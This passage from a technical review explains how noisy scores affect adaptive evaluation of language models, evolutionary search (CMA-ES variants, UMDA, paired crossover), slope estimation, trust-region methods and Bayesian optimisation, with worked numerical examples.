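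Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many calls as equal allocation. Their results support this for four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute. In the other four, the largest error was 0.02 to 0.06 points higher with 50,000 adaptive calls than with 100,000 equally allocated calls. The method also requires a large budget, because it called the judge about 20 times per response before it began to adapt. With a warm-up of about 11 calls, the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls. A developer limited to three calls per response would have to use equal allocation. Because the method estimates the judge's average rating, the extra precision does not correct the judge's biases.

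A developer may care less about the exact pass rate on each test prompt than about how many prompts a system passes reliably. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate the number of prompts whose pass rate exceeds a chosen threshold. They keep a probability distribution for each pass rate and update it after every output. They generate the next output from the prompt they expect to most reduce the variance of the count.

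Suppose the threshold is 50% and all pass rates are equally likely before any runs. A prompt that has passed ten times out of ten has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of a true rate below the threshold, so another run would add almost no information. For a prompt that has passed five times out of ten, the chance is one half, so it should get the next run. OCBA also concentrates evaluations where the decision is close.

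Kher and colleagues compared this method with spreading the runs evenly over all prompts. On two small benchmarks of multi-step tasks, ALFWorld (15 household tasks in a text-based simulation) and GAIA (27 questions that need web searches), the method needed 43–44% fewer outputs on average for the same estimate. On MT-Bench, where the question was which of two models gave the better answer, it needed less than half as many. It made little difference on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the tested model behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

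### Finding the best model

Organisers of model comparisons usually score every model on every test item, although most readers only want to know which models are at the top. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) replayed 37 human evaluations from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. The evaluations averaged 15 systems and 570 texts each, with about 290,000 human scores in total. Every system started with five texts. After that, each system's chance of getting the next evaluation was inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader got about twice as many evaluations as the runner-up.

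Zouhar and colleagues measured how well the resulting ranking agreed with the full one, using a rank correlation that gives more weight to mistakes near the top. The correlation averaged 0.924 when all systems got equal numbers of evaluations, 0.951 with rank-based sampling and 0.949 with successive rejects. A more elaborate rule, which estimated the noise and the gaps between systems much as OCBA does, reached 0.950. Even a greedy method that was given the true ranking reached only 0.951, so the more elaborate rule had little room to improve.

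Assuming equal noise, Zouhar and colleagues also prove that a system's share of the evaluations should be proportional to √w, where w is the weight the aim gives to its place in the ranking. Their correlation used weights of 1/rank², which leads to the 1/rank rule. If all places matter equally, equal allocation is optimal.

Unequal allocation can also make a comparison unfair. If all systems go through the same list of texts and the easy ones come first, the leading systems get further down the list and face harder texts, which lowers their averages. In this case, the correlation fell to 0.849 for rank-based sampling and 0.749 for successive rejects, compared with 0.873 for equal allocation. Zouhar and colleagues corrected for this by filling in the missing scores with a model that treats each score as the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and noise. This raised the two correlations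 to 0.903 and 0.912. Putting the texts in random order avoids the problem.

All these results come from replays of existing data, in which the annotators couldn't react to the allocation. In live use, annotators would see more and more output from the best systems and might become stricter. WMT's organisers nevertheless adopted a dynamic allocation for their 2026 competition.

### Dividing new responses among questions

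In best-of-N with a trained reward model, the whole budget goes to generating new responses, but a developer can still divide it unequally among questions. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) describes a method that generates one response per question in each round and drops a question as soon as one of its responses scores above a threshold.

A model that answers a question correctly with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to get one correct answer. 100 questions with success probabilities of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100% therefore need about 519 attempts on average. Equal allocation would need 100 attempts per question, or 10,000 in total, to give the hardest question an average of one correct answer. Zuo and Zhu prove a general version of this result, assuming that a response scores above the threshold if and only if it is correct.

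This assumption holds when a program can check the answers, as on LiveCodeBench, where the code can be run. There, dropping solved questions raised the share of questions solved by about 6 to 10 percentage points for three small models, at average budgets of 8 or 16 responses per question. The gain was smaller when a reward model had to pick the final answer. On 500 mathematics questions, with Llama 3.2 1B and an average of 16 responses each, the share of questions with at least one correct response rose by 10.7 points, but the share for which the chosen response was correct rose by 2.5 points. A reward model that overrates a wrong answer can also end the search on that question too early.

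Questions that the model cannot solve never leave the pool, so they use up budget that could have helped with other questions. The basic method did poorly on questions that the model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. A variant that favoured questions with more varied answers did better, because answers to unsolvable questions were often incomplete or badly formatted and so varied less.

When users are waiting, sampling one response at a time is slow, even though it generates the fewest responses. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, therefore allow at most two batches, each generated in parallel. They convert the best reward so far into a quantile u, the share of the model's possible responses to that prompt that would score lower. The expected gain in u from N more responses is then

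1 − u − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N+1).

Eight more responses raise the best one so far by 29 percentile points on average if it is at the 60th percentile, but by only 3 if it is at the 90th. The method generates the second batch only if this gain outweighs the extra computation and waiting time, which it predicts from how long the first batch took. In simulations, it reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-N with less combined computation and waiting time. Both the gain and the comparison use the reward model's scores, so they would overstate the benefit to users wherever those scores are wrong.

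## Which evolutionary and other population-based methods hold up under noise?

In the calculations so far, a wrong score could only affect which candidate a searcher tested further or chose at the end. It does more damage in an evolutionary algorithm, because each generation's scores determine where the next generation's candidates come from. A few wrong scores can therefore move the whole search in the wrong direction. But a population also contains many scores from the same region, and their errors partly cancel. Most of the methods that cope best with noise make good use of this.

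### One generation of CMA-ES

Much recent work on noisy evolutionary search builds on CMA-ES. The normal distribution from which it samples has a centre, a step size that sets how widely the candidates scatter, and a covariance matrix that sets the shape of the cloud. Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, set out one generation, which runs roughly as follows:

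1. Draw N candidates from the distribution.
2. Score the candidates and rank them.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the q best candidates (the parents), with more weight on the better ranks.
4. Adjust the step size and the covariance matrix, using the steps that led to the best candidates.

Noise enters in step 2. CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, so errors that leave the order unchanged have no effect, but wrong ranks distort both later steps.

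Suppose the aim is to minimise x², the centre is at 2, and the four candidates are 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 and 2.6. Their true values are 1.96, 3.24, 5.29 and 6.76. Averaging the best two candidates moves the centre to 1.6, closer to the optimum at 0. If the scores contain errors of +2.1, −0.3, −1.7 and +0.4, the best two scores belong to 1.8 and 2.3, and the centre moves to 2.05, slightly away from the optimum. The step size and covariance matrix also adapt to this wrong choice.

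If the noise stays constant, wrong ranks become more common as the search approaches the optimum. Suppose that, for the same problem, one candidate is 10% closer to the optimum than the centre is, another is 10% further away, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When the centre is at a distance of 3 from the optimum, the two scores are in the wrong order 0.5% of the time. This rises to 13% at a distance of 2, 39% at 1, and 47% at 0.5, where the order is nearly random.

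Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, derives how the number of repeats has to grow on the noisy sphere, a standard test problem in which the true objective is the squared distance from the optimum. Each time the distance halves, the true difference between candidates falls to a quarter, so ranking them equally well takes 16 times as many repeats. If each generation covers 5% of the remaining distance, the number of repeats has to grow by about 23% per generation. The total budget therefore also has to grow about 16-fold for each halving of the distance, even with the best possible number of repeats at every stage.

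### Ways of handling wrong ranks

Halim and colleagues describe several versions of CMA-ES for noisy problems. All of them address fresh noise, and none can correct a fixed error.

Two versions of CMA-ES change the population size. PSA-CMA-ES enlarges the population when successive updates of the distribution don't point in a consistent direction; otherwise the population can stay small. OPL-CMA-ES measures the noise more directly, by scoring some candidates a second time and checking how much their ranks change. It enlarges the population when the changes are large.

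LRA-CMA-ES keeps the population at its default size and adapts the learning rates, which control how much one generation can change the centre and the covariance matrix. It estimates how much of each update is signal rather than noise, and lowers the learning rates when the noise is too strong. Each generation then has less influence, so the errors of successive generations partly cancel, but the search moves more slowly.

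RA-CMA-ES changes how many times it evaluates each candidate. It splits each candidate's evaluations into two halves, computes an update from each half, and measures how well the two updates agree. If they agree poorly, it increases the number of evaluations per candidate. Its designers were concerned that the other two approaches may be unreliable when the noise is proportional to the objective.

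Dinu and colleagues' method has a confusingly similar name, AR-CMA-ES, but it calculates the number of repeats from a formula. They derive a lower bound on the expected improvement in one generation, divide it by the number of repeats, and choose the number that maximises the result. The formula gives more repeats when the noise variance is large and fewer when the objective is steep. It assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance, and it needs estimates of that variance and of how quickly the slope can change. Dinu and colleagues report that, on artificial test functions, their method came close to the optimum more often than existing ones.

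Halim and colleagues' own method, CR-CMA-ES, gives extra repeats only to candidates whose ranks matter and are still uncertain. With a population of 20, it works as follows:

1. Score every candidate three times.
2. Compare every pair of candidates with Welch's t-test, a test for a difference between two means that allows for unequal variances. The confidence level is 75%.
3. Rank the candidates by how many of these comparisons they win, and then by how many they tie.
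4. Score the ten highest-ranked candidates again, along with any others that are statistically tied with them. Each candidate has a maximum number of scores, which is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of its noise and initially averages 30.
5. Return to step 2 until no relevant ties remain or the tied candidates have reached their limits.

If more than half the population is still tied at the end of a generation, the algorithm raises the average limit by 20%. Like OCBA, the method uses few evaluations on clearly poor candidates. A generation can use from 60 to about 600 evaluations.

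### Larger populations or repeated scores?

The alternative to explicit averaging is implicit averaging, which scores each candidate in a large population only once. With 1,024 evaluations per generation, one could score 1,024 candidates once each, 4 candidates 256 times each, or choose one of many splits in between.

The theoretical case for implicit averaging comes from Arnold and Beyer's analysis of the noisy sphere. Kruisselbrink quotes their formula for the progress of an evolution strategy that averages its parents with equal weights. For a large number of variables it simplifies to

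progress ≈ c·h/√(1 + v²) − h²/(2q).

Progress is the share of the remaining distance that one generation covers, multiplied by the number of variables. The step size h is also rescaled by the number of variables and the remaining distance. The ratio of the noise to the true differences between candidates is v, so longer steps make it smaller. As before, q is the number of parents, and c depends on how strict the selection is (about 1.25 if the best quarter become parents). The first term is the gain from selection, which noise reduces. The second is the loss from the random sideways part of each step, and averaging more parents reduces this loss.

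For example, suppose there are 100 variables and the noise has a standard deviation of 40% of the current objective value. A searcher has 160 evaluations and uses the best step size for each plan. The full version of the formula gives these results:

| Plan for 160 evaluations | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|
| Four generations of 40 candidates, one score each | about 2% |
| One generation of 40 candidates, four scores each | about 3% |
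| One generation of 160 candidates, one score each | about 8% |

Repeated scoring and the larger population each lower the noise ratio v from 2.3 to about 1. But the larger population allows steps twice as long, because averaging 40 parents instead of 10 removes more of the sideways movement.

Kruisselbrink's experiments partly support this result. On ten noisy test functions with 10,000 evaluations each, he compared larger populations, repeated scores and three schemes that adapt the number of repeats during the search. For CMA-ES, larger populations ranked first on all ten functions. On Rastrigin's function, which has many local optima, the median final value (lower is better) was 3.3 with a larger population and 13.4 with repeats.

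CMA-ES worked best with populations of 40 to 100 candidates, well above the default of 10. Smaller populations stopped improving early, and larger ones used up the budget before converging. Kruisselbrink tuned the population size and the fixed number of repeats separately for each function, which a user with a single budget could not do. The adaptive schemes avoid this tuning, but in CMA-ES they did no better overall than well-chosen fixed numbers of repeats. In another evolution strategy, with a default population of 35, larger populations came first on only three of the ten functions, and the methods gave similar results overall.

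In *Implicit and Explicit Averaging Strategies for Simulation-Based Optimization of a Real-World Production*, Diaz and Handl (2015) compared implicit and explicit averaging on a factory simulation. A genetic algorithm chose how much to make in each of 41 production processes when some of the work centres broke down at random. They ran the search 60 times per method, with 25,000 simulation runs each time. They then simulated every final plan 1,000 more times to estimate its true average profit.

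| Method | Generations | Mean profit, fewer breakdowns | Mean profit, more breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 plans, 10 runs each | 50 | $556,000 | $543,000 |
| 50 plans, 1 run each | 500 | $704,000 | $708,000 |
| 100 plans, 1 run each | 250 | $715,000 | $703,000 |
| 100 plans, 1 run each, last generation re-scored | 240 | $708,000 | $723,000 |

Repeating every evaluation ten times lowered profit by more than a fifth, mainly because it left time for only 50 generations. Diaz and Handl suggest that repeats might do better if the search could run until it converged. The result doesn't show that large populations are needed, because a population of 50 plans did about as well as one of 100.

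Re-scoring the last generation took up to 1,000 of the 25,000 runs. It had no clear effect when breakdowns were less common. When they were more common, it gave a better distribution of profits than the other methods, although the difference wasn't significant in a rank test. This fits the earlier calculations, since a single score is a poor basis for the final choice even if it is good enough to guide the search.

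The theory applies to a smooth, symmetric, bowl-shaped objective with constant noise. According to Halim and colleagues, *Revisiting Implicit and Explicit Averaging for Noisy Optimization* (Ahrari, Elsayed and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches under many settings and found that the advantage of implicit averaging depends on the objective being steep and symmetric around the optimum and on the noise being the same everywhere.

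Each condition has a plausible explanation. On a steep slope, single scores already put most candidates in the right order. Symmetry matters because the algorithm averages its parents. If the objective rises quickly on one side of the optimum and slowly on the other, more of the selected candidates lie on the gentle side, which pulls their average to that side. If the noise varies between regions, the noisier ones produce more extreme scores, so a method that ranks single scores will select too many candidates from them.

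In *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search*, Morinaga and Akimoto (2024) add that a larger population never makes the ranking exact. If single scores put an average pair of candidates in the right order 60% of the time, that rate is the same for 10 candidates or 1,000. Scoring each candidate repeatedly can raise it towards 100%. Unlike a method that relies on identifying one best candidate, CMA-ES can still make progress with a poor ranking, because the average of many parents tends to lie in the right direction.

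### Tests with constant and varying noise

Halim and colleagues tested whether these conditions matter in practice. They created 100 problems by combining ten test functions, five noise patterns and two noise levels. Every function had ten variables, and each algorithm ran 31 times per problem with 100,000 evaluations per run. They counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant.

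The closest competitor to CR-CMA-ES was OPL-CMA-ES, which enlarges its population when ranks are unstable. When the variables had upper and lower limits, CR-CMA-ES won on 48 problems, tied on 15 and lost on 37. The result depended strongly on the pattern of noise:

| Noise | CR-CMA-ES won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Rising towards the optimum | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Lowest at a middling value of the objective | 8 | 5 | 7 |
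| Proportional to the objective, vanishing at the optimum | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Rising and falling in waves | 17 | 3 | 0 |

CR-CMA-ES lost most of the problems with constant noise, as Arnold and Beyer's theory would suggest. It also lost most of those where the noise rises towards the optimum, perhaps because that noise becomes almost constant once the search gets close. It did best where candidates of similar quality can have very different amounts of noise.

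In an illustrative test with one variable and wave-shaped noise, the population of OPL-CMA-ES moved away from the optimum into a region of high noise, because lucky scores there looked better than accurate ones elsewhere. A genetic algorithm using Halim and colleagues' confidence ranking found the optimum in the same test.

CR-CMA-ES also beat LRA-CMA-ES, the version with adaptive learning rates, on 85 problems and lost on 7. It beat RA-CMA-ES, which adapts the number of repeats, on 45 problems, tied on 42 and lost on 13. The researchers were testing their own method on problems they put together themselves. They left out PSA-CMA-ES, so the comparison covers only one of the two methods that adapt the population size.

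How the algorithms handled limits on the variables had a surprisingly large effect. The original versions of the competing algorithms ignore these limits, so Halim and colleagues also tested versions that move any value outside the limits to the nearest permitted one. This change alone took RA-CMA-ES from second-worst of the tested algorithms to third-best. CR-CMA-ES beat RA-CMA-ES on 81 problems without the change and on 45 with it. Part of the improvement was accidental, because one of the ten functions has optimal solutions exactly on its limits. Even so, when a comparison ignores limits, readers could easily mistake an algorithm's poor handling of them for poor handling of noise.

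Halim and colleagues also built their ranking method into a genetic algorithm with a population of 100 and compared it with simpler ways of repeating evaluations. Compared with scoring every candidate 30 times, it won on 42 problems, tied on 55 and lost on 3. Nearly all of the advantage came on problems where the noise varied in proportion to the objective or in waves. With constant noise, it tied on 16 of 20 problems. It won on 71 problems against a version that allocated scores in proportion to the noise standard deviation alone. That agrees with the earlier example, in which this rule used half the budget on a noisy but clearly inferior candidate.

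In two simulated chemistry problems, which involved mixing dyes to match a target colour, CR-CMA-ES was competitive with the other versions and its proposed solution fluctuated much less from one generation to the next. Fluctuation can make a run end on a worse solution than one it found earlier. On one test problem, RA-CMA-ES found the optimum but had moved away from it by the last generation.

These results favour a larger population when the noise is roughly constant, and repeated scoring of selected candidates when the noise varies a lot between similar candidates. Scoring a few dozen varied candidates ten times each would usually show which case applies.

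### Problems with yes-or-no choices

CMA-ES needs continuous variables, but many design problems consist of yes-or-no choices, such as which items to include in a shipment. A standard test problem of this kind is OneMax, in which each candidate is a string of n bits and the true objective is the number of ones. OneMax is trivial without noise, so the effect of noise is easy to see.

The simplest method is a hill climber, which keeps one string, changes it at random and accepts the change if the score improves. Suppose the true score is the number of ones in a 100-bit string, and the climber flips one bit at a time, scores both strings afresh and keeps the one with the higher score. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5, the climber chooses correctly only 56% of the time, because the true difference is just 1. When the string has 90 ones, nine flips out of ten are harmful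 and the climber accepts 44% of those, so it loses ones faster than it gains them. It settles at about 56 ones, compared with an average of 50 in a random string.

The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) learns from the whole population instead. Each generation has three steps:

1. Draw a large number of strings and score each one once.
2. Keep the better half, and calculate the share of ones at each position.
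3. Draw the next generation's bits with these shares as probabilities.

The share of ones starts at 50% at every position. Without noise, one round of selection on a 100-bit problem raises it to 54.0% on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 reduces this to 52.8%, and a standard deviation of 10 reduces it to 51.8%. Noise therefore slows the algorithm but doesn't reverse its direction. With 460 strings in the better half, chance moves each share by about 2.3 percentage points per generation, so the share falls at some positions at first. But chance moves it in varying directions, while selection favours ones in every generation.

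The paired-crossover algorithm also relies on a population. It takes two parents, builds children by choosing each bit at random from either parent, and keeps the child with the better score. Keeping the wrong child does little damage, because the rejected child's bits usually survive elsewhere in the population. The algorithm uses no mutation, so it doesn't keep introducing harmful changes as the hill climber does.

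*Evolutionary and Estimation of Distribution Algorithms for Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy* (Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe, 2023) compared six methods on OneMax with 100 bits and noise levels from 1 to 10. UMDA and paired crossover found the optimum at every level. The hill climber failed even at the lowest level, which fits an earlier proof that, for strings of this length, it can handle only noise with a standard deviation below about 0.23. A mutation-based population method also failed. The results were the same when each bit had a random weight between 1 and 100.

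The other two methods that failed, the compact genetic algorithm and population-based incremental learning, also sample from a learned distribution, so such sampling is not enough by itself to withstand noise. Mathematicians have proved that the compact genetic algorithm can solve noisy OneMax, but their upper bound on the number of steps is more than a million for 100 bits and noise of 10. The experiment allowed about 94,000 evaluations at that noise level.

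The settings that Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe took from the proof may also have made the algorithm slow. It draws two strings at a time and shifts its probabilities towards the better one. With a noise level of 10, each shift was about 1/32,000, so a probability would need at least 16,000 shifts in the right direction to rise from one half to one. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe also set every budget at twice the number of evaluations that paired crossover needed on average. A larger budget or different settings might have changed the results for the methods that failed, but probably not for the hill climber.

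Scoring each candidate repeatedly would help the hill climber, but it would take many evaluations. When the noise variance equals the number of bits n, even the fastest known method for OneMax needs a number of evaluations proportional to n² if it relies on repeats. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe contrast this with paired crossover, for which the proven upper limit is proportional to n(log n)². On this problem, where every variable contributes separately and the noise is constant, averaging over a population is more efficient than averaging repeated scores of each candidate, as it is on the noisy sphere.

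Further experiments tested UMDA and paired crossover on harder problems with 50 to 200 yes-or-no choices. Both always solved the subset-sum problem (finding numbers that add up to a target), and UMDA was faster. On the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items within a weight limit), both found good solutions but not the best ones, and UMDA did slightly better when the noise was high.

Noise in a constraint caused far more trouble than noise in the objective. The set-cover problem requires covering 100 elements with as few subsets as possible. When Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe added noise to the check that each element was covered, both methods did badly, even at low noise levels. This is probably because, as the check is defined, an element covered by only one chosen subset passes just half the time, however small the noise. An efficient solution might cover 20 elements only once, and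 would then pass about one time in a million.

Both methods worked well after the constraint check was replaced with a large penalty in the score for each uncovered element, with noise affecting only the total. Where a program can check a constraint exactly, it is therefore better to keep noise out of that check.

These experiments don't include tabu search, particle swarms or differential evolution. *A Hybrid Tabu/Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization of Multi-Objective Runway Operations* (Soykan, 2016) pairs tabu search with scatter search, which keeps a small set of good but varied solutions and combines them. On data from a major American airport, the method produced better runway schedules than both first-come-first-served and planning that ignored uncertainty. This is evidence for including uncertainty in the simulation, but it doesn't show whether another search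 method would have coped better with the noise.

Particle swarms and differential evolution both rely on comparing individual scores, as the hill climber does. Each particle stores the best position it has found, and in differential evolution a new candidate replaces its parent if it scores better. A large population may therefore protect these methods from noise less than it protects UMDA or CMA-ES.

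### When averaging makes things worse

Explicit averaging assumes that the mean of many scores is more reliable than a single score. This holds for normally distributed noise, but it can fail when extreme values are common. Morinaga and Akimoto analyse the problem using stable distributions, a family in which a number α between 0 and 2 describes the tails. At α = 2 the distribution is normal, and smaller values mean heavier tails. The mean of K scores is noisier than a single score by a factor of

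K^(1/α − 1).

For 100 scores, this gives the following values.

| α | Example | Noise in the mean of 100 scores, relative to one score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Normal distribution | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | – | 0.22 |
| 1 | Cauchy distribution | 1 |
| 0.5 | Lévy distribution | 100 |

With α = 1.5, averaging still works but needs more repeats: halving the noise takes eight scores instead of four. With α = 1, averaging does not reduce the noise. Below 1, it makes the ranking worse, because one huge value tends to dominate the sum and remains very large even after division by the number of scores. The distribution has no finite mean when α is 1 or less, so the average does not converge as more scores are added.

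Morinaga and Akimoto propose sign averaging as an alternative. To compare two candidates, it pairs up their scores and counts how often each candidate wins. The candidate with more wins ranks higher, and the size of each win makes no difference. One extreme score can therefore change only one comparison. If d is the better candidate's chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing, then the probability of ranking the two correctly after K comparisons is at least

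1 − exp(−K·d²/2).

If the better candidate wins 60% of the time, d is 0.2, and this formula guarantees 95% reliability with 150 scores per candidate. The guarantee is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that about 65 scores would be enough.

With more than two candidates, comparisons can be circular: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Morinaga and Akimoto therefore rank each candidate by how many others beat it, and tied candidates share their weights equally. CR-CMA-ES also counts wins, but it decides each one with a test of means, so heavy tails could still distort its rankings.

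Morinaga and Akimoto tested both kinds of averaging in CMA-ES with 20 variables and up to 50 scores per candidate. With normal noise, sign averaging was almost as accurate as ordinary averaging. With Cauchy noise, and with symmetric noise at α = 0.5, sign averaging was clearly better and improved with more repeats, while ordinary averaging did not improve or got worse. With Lévy noise, which is asymmetric, more repeats helped on two of the three test functions and made no difference on the third.

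Sign averaging can choose the wrong design when the user cares about the mean. Suppose one design always earns 10, while another earns nothing 90% of the time and 200 otherwise. The second earns 20 on average but loses nine comparisons out of ten, so sign averaging would choose the first. Morinaga and Akimoto's guarantee concerns the order of the medians, and it requires noise that is symmetric or has the same distribution for every candidate.

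Scores with fixed limits, such as pass rates or grades from 1 to 10, always have a finite mean and variance, so ordinary averaging works. Sign averaging is more useful for scores without such limits, such as waiting times or financial losses, but only if their extreme values are errors rather than outcomes the user cares about.

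## When do local search, gradient estimates and fitted models do better?

Population-based methods average out noise, but they use many evaluations before each move. Other methods are designed to get more information from each evaluation by estimating the slope of the objective, comparing a few neighbouring points, or fitting a surface to the scores so far.

### Estimating the slope

The simplest slope estimate changes one variable at a time. For variable j, the finite-difference estimate is

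gⱼ = [y(x + h·eⱼ) − y(x − h·eⱼ)] / (2h),

where eⱼ is a step of one unit in variable j alone. With d variables, a full gradient takes 2d evaluations.

Noise makes it hard to choose h when the slope at x is estimated from scores at x − h and x + h. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the slope estimate has a standard deviation of σ/(h√2), which grows as h shrinks. If h is large, the true slope may change between the two points and bias the estimate. For example, the objective x³ has a true slope of 3 at x = 1. With σ = 1, setting h = 0.1 gives estimates that average 3.01 with a standard deviation of about 7.1, while h = 1 gives estimates that average 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

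| h | Error from the size of the step | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Repeating each evaluation makes a smaller h usable. Even with the best h for each number of repeats, halving the total error takes eight times as many evaluations, whereas halving the error of an ordinary mean takes four times as many.

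SPSA changes all the variables at once. It draws a random vector Δ, usually with +1 or −1 in each position, and uses the same two scores for every component of the gradient:

gⱼ = [y(x + cΔ) − y(x − cΔ)] / (2cΔⱼ).

If two variables have true slopes of 3 and 1 and there is no noise, SPSA estimates the slopes as (4, 4) when Δ is (1, 1) and (2, −2) when Δ is (1, −1). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (3, 1), so the errors tend to cancel over many steps. *Variational Quantum Eigensolver* (2024) compares methods for tuning 24 settings of a quantum circuit. Each update takes 48 evaluations with finite differences and 2 with SPSA, or 24,000 against 1,000 over 500 updates.

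SPSA needs one schedule for shrinking the perturbation c during the search and another for shrinking the step length a, which multiplies the estimated slope. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization with Simultaneous Statistical Inference for Optimal Performance*, give the usual conditions. The step lengths must add up to infinity, so that the search can't stop short, but the sum of a²/c² must be finite, so that the effect of noise in the slopes dies out. For a smooth objective with a single valley, the expected distance from the optimum after n steps of their version of SPSA shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3).

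Halving the distance with SPSA therefore takes eight times as many evaluations, compared with about 16 times for the evolution strategies that Kruisselbrink analysed on the noisy sphere. This is probably because SPSA can keep its two test points far apart while taking small steps, whereas a standard evolution strategy uses one step size for both. The advantage depends on suitable schedules. If a is too large at the start, a single bad slope estimate can send the search far in the wrong direction.

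### Common random numbers

Much of the noise in a difference disappears if both candidates face the same random events. The newspaper vendor could simulate 80 and 90 papers on the same days instead of on separate ones. A quiet day then lowers both profits, and much of its effect cancels. For two scores A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B),

so the technique, known as common random numbers, helps whenever the two scores rise and fall together. For the vendor, the daily difference in profit has a standard deviation of 74 on separate days and 23 on shared days. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2.5 takes about 880 days per stock level in the first case and about 85 in the second.

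The gain is larger for finite differences, because neighbouring candidates respond to events in almost the same way. When the candidates are tested on separate days, the standard deviation of the vendor's estimated profit per extra paper rises from 7 for a gap of ten papers to about 73 for a gap of one. When they are tested on the same days, it stays between 2 and 3 for both gaps. *Simulation-Optimization of Systems of Optimizers* (He, 2026) reports that, in a simulated supply chain with 1,000 products, common random numbers reduced the variance of a difference by a factor of more than 10,000 in the best case, when the system was close to full capacity.

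The technique requires control over the randomness. It can be used in a simulator, which can replay the same demand, but not in a field trial that depends on the weather. Amici, Shashaani and Jain (2026), in *Stratified adaptive sampling for derivative-free stochastic trust-region optimization*, also point out that the best design for a fixed sample of random inputs need not be the best for new ones. Using one set of random numbers for the whole search therefore replaces noise that varies between evaluations with a fixed error. Testing every version of a chatbot's instructions on the same thirty questions has the same effect. Drawing a new set of random numbers for each round of comparisons avoids this error and keeps most of the benefit.

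### Nelder-Mead

Direct search methods compare scores without estimating a gradient. *Simulation optimization* (2017), a review of the field, notes that they still work where the objective has kinks and therefore no gradient. The best-known is Nelder-Mead, which keeps d + 1 points for d variables, so two variables give a triangle. At each step, it reflects the worst point through the centre of the others and scores the new point. The new point replaces the worst one unless it scores worse than all the others, in which case Nelder-Mead tries a point closer to the centre.

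A step usually takes only one or two new evaluations, even with many variables. However, a few unlucky scores can make the triangle contract when it should have moved. This shrinks the true differences between its corners while the noise stays the same, so further mistakes become more likely and the search can stall far from any optimum. A lucky score can also hold one corner in place for a long time. In 1996, Barton and Ivey proposed shrinking the triangle less sharply and rescoring its best corner whenever it shrinks.

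### Trust regions that sample more as they shrink

A trust-region method fits a simple model, such as a plane or a bowl, to scores from a small region around the current point. It then tests the point where the model predicts the best result. STRONG, a method from 2013, moves there only if the measured improvement is statistically significant and large enough compared with the prediction. The region grows if the model predicted well and shrinks if it predicted badly.

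A small region needs precise scores, for the same reason as a search close to the optimum of the noisy sphere. ASTRO-DF builds this into its sampling rule. As Ha and Shashaani (2023), in *Iteration Complexity and Finite-Time Efficiency of Adaptive Sampling Trust-Region Methods*, describe it, the algorithm keeps simulating a point until

σ̂/√n ≤ κr²/√λ,

where σ̂ is the estimated noise, n the number of runs so far, r the radius and κ a scaling constant. The minimum number of runs, λ, rises slowly during the search. Suppose that σ̂ is 2 and that a radius of 1 requires a standard error of 0.5, which takes 16 runs. If λ stays the same, a radius of 0.5 takes 256 runs per point and a radius of 0.25 takes 4,096.

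The rule also addresses the trade-off in finite differences. The fitted model's slope has an error of roughly r² + E/r, where E is the error in the mean scores. Because the rule keeps E proportional to r², both terms approach zero as the region shrinks.

ASTRO-DF's weakness is that it can shrink its search radius too early. With Ha and Shashaani's settings, each rejected step reduces the radius by a quarter, which roughly triples the runs needed per point. Their refined version rejects fewer steps because the search can move to one of the points used to fit the model if that point scores better than the model's predicted best point. On a 13-variable project-scheduling problem, the search completed 100 iterations in 30,000 runs with this change and about 40 without it. The refined version also fits a simpler quadratic, which needs 2d + 1 points for d variables. With 13 variables, that is 27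 points instead of the 105 for a full quadratic.

### Bayesian optimisation with noisy scores

A trust region mostly discards what it learned elsewhere, whereas Bayesian optimisation keeps every score. Its Gaussian process gives each untested point a predicted mean m and an uncertainty s. A popular rule for choosing the next point is to maximise the expected improvement over the best value so far, B:

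EI = (m − B)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), with z = (m − B)/s,

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

With exact scores, s is zero at every tested point, so the rule never wastes an evaluation on retesting one. *Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes using Gaussian Process Emulation* (2021) explains that the guarantee of eventually finding the optimum depends on this property, which noise removes. Noise also inflates B. Suppose the best candidate so far has a true value of 10 but got a lucky score of 12, and a new point has a predicted mean of 10 and an uncertainty of 1. The new point's expected improvement is 0.40 over the true value but less than 0.01 over the lucky score, so the search may ignore a promising point.

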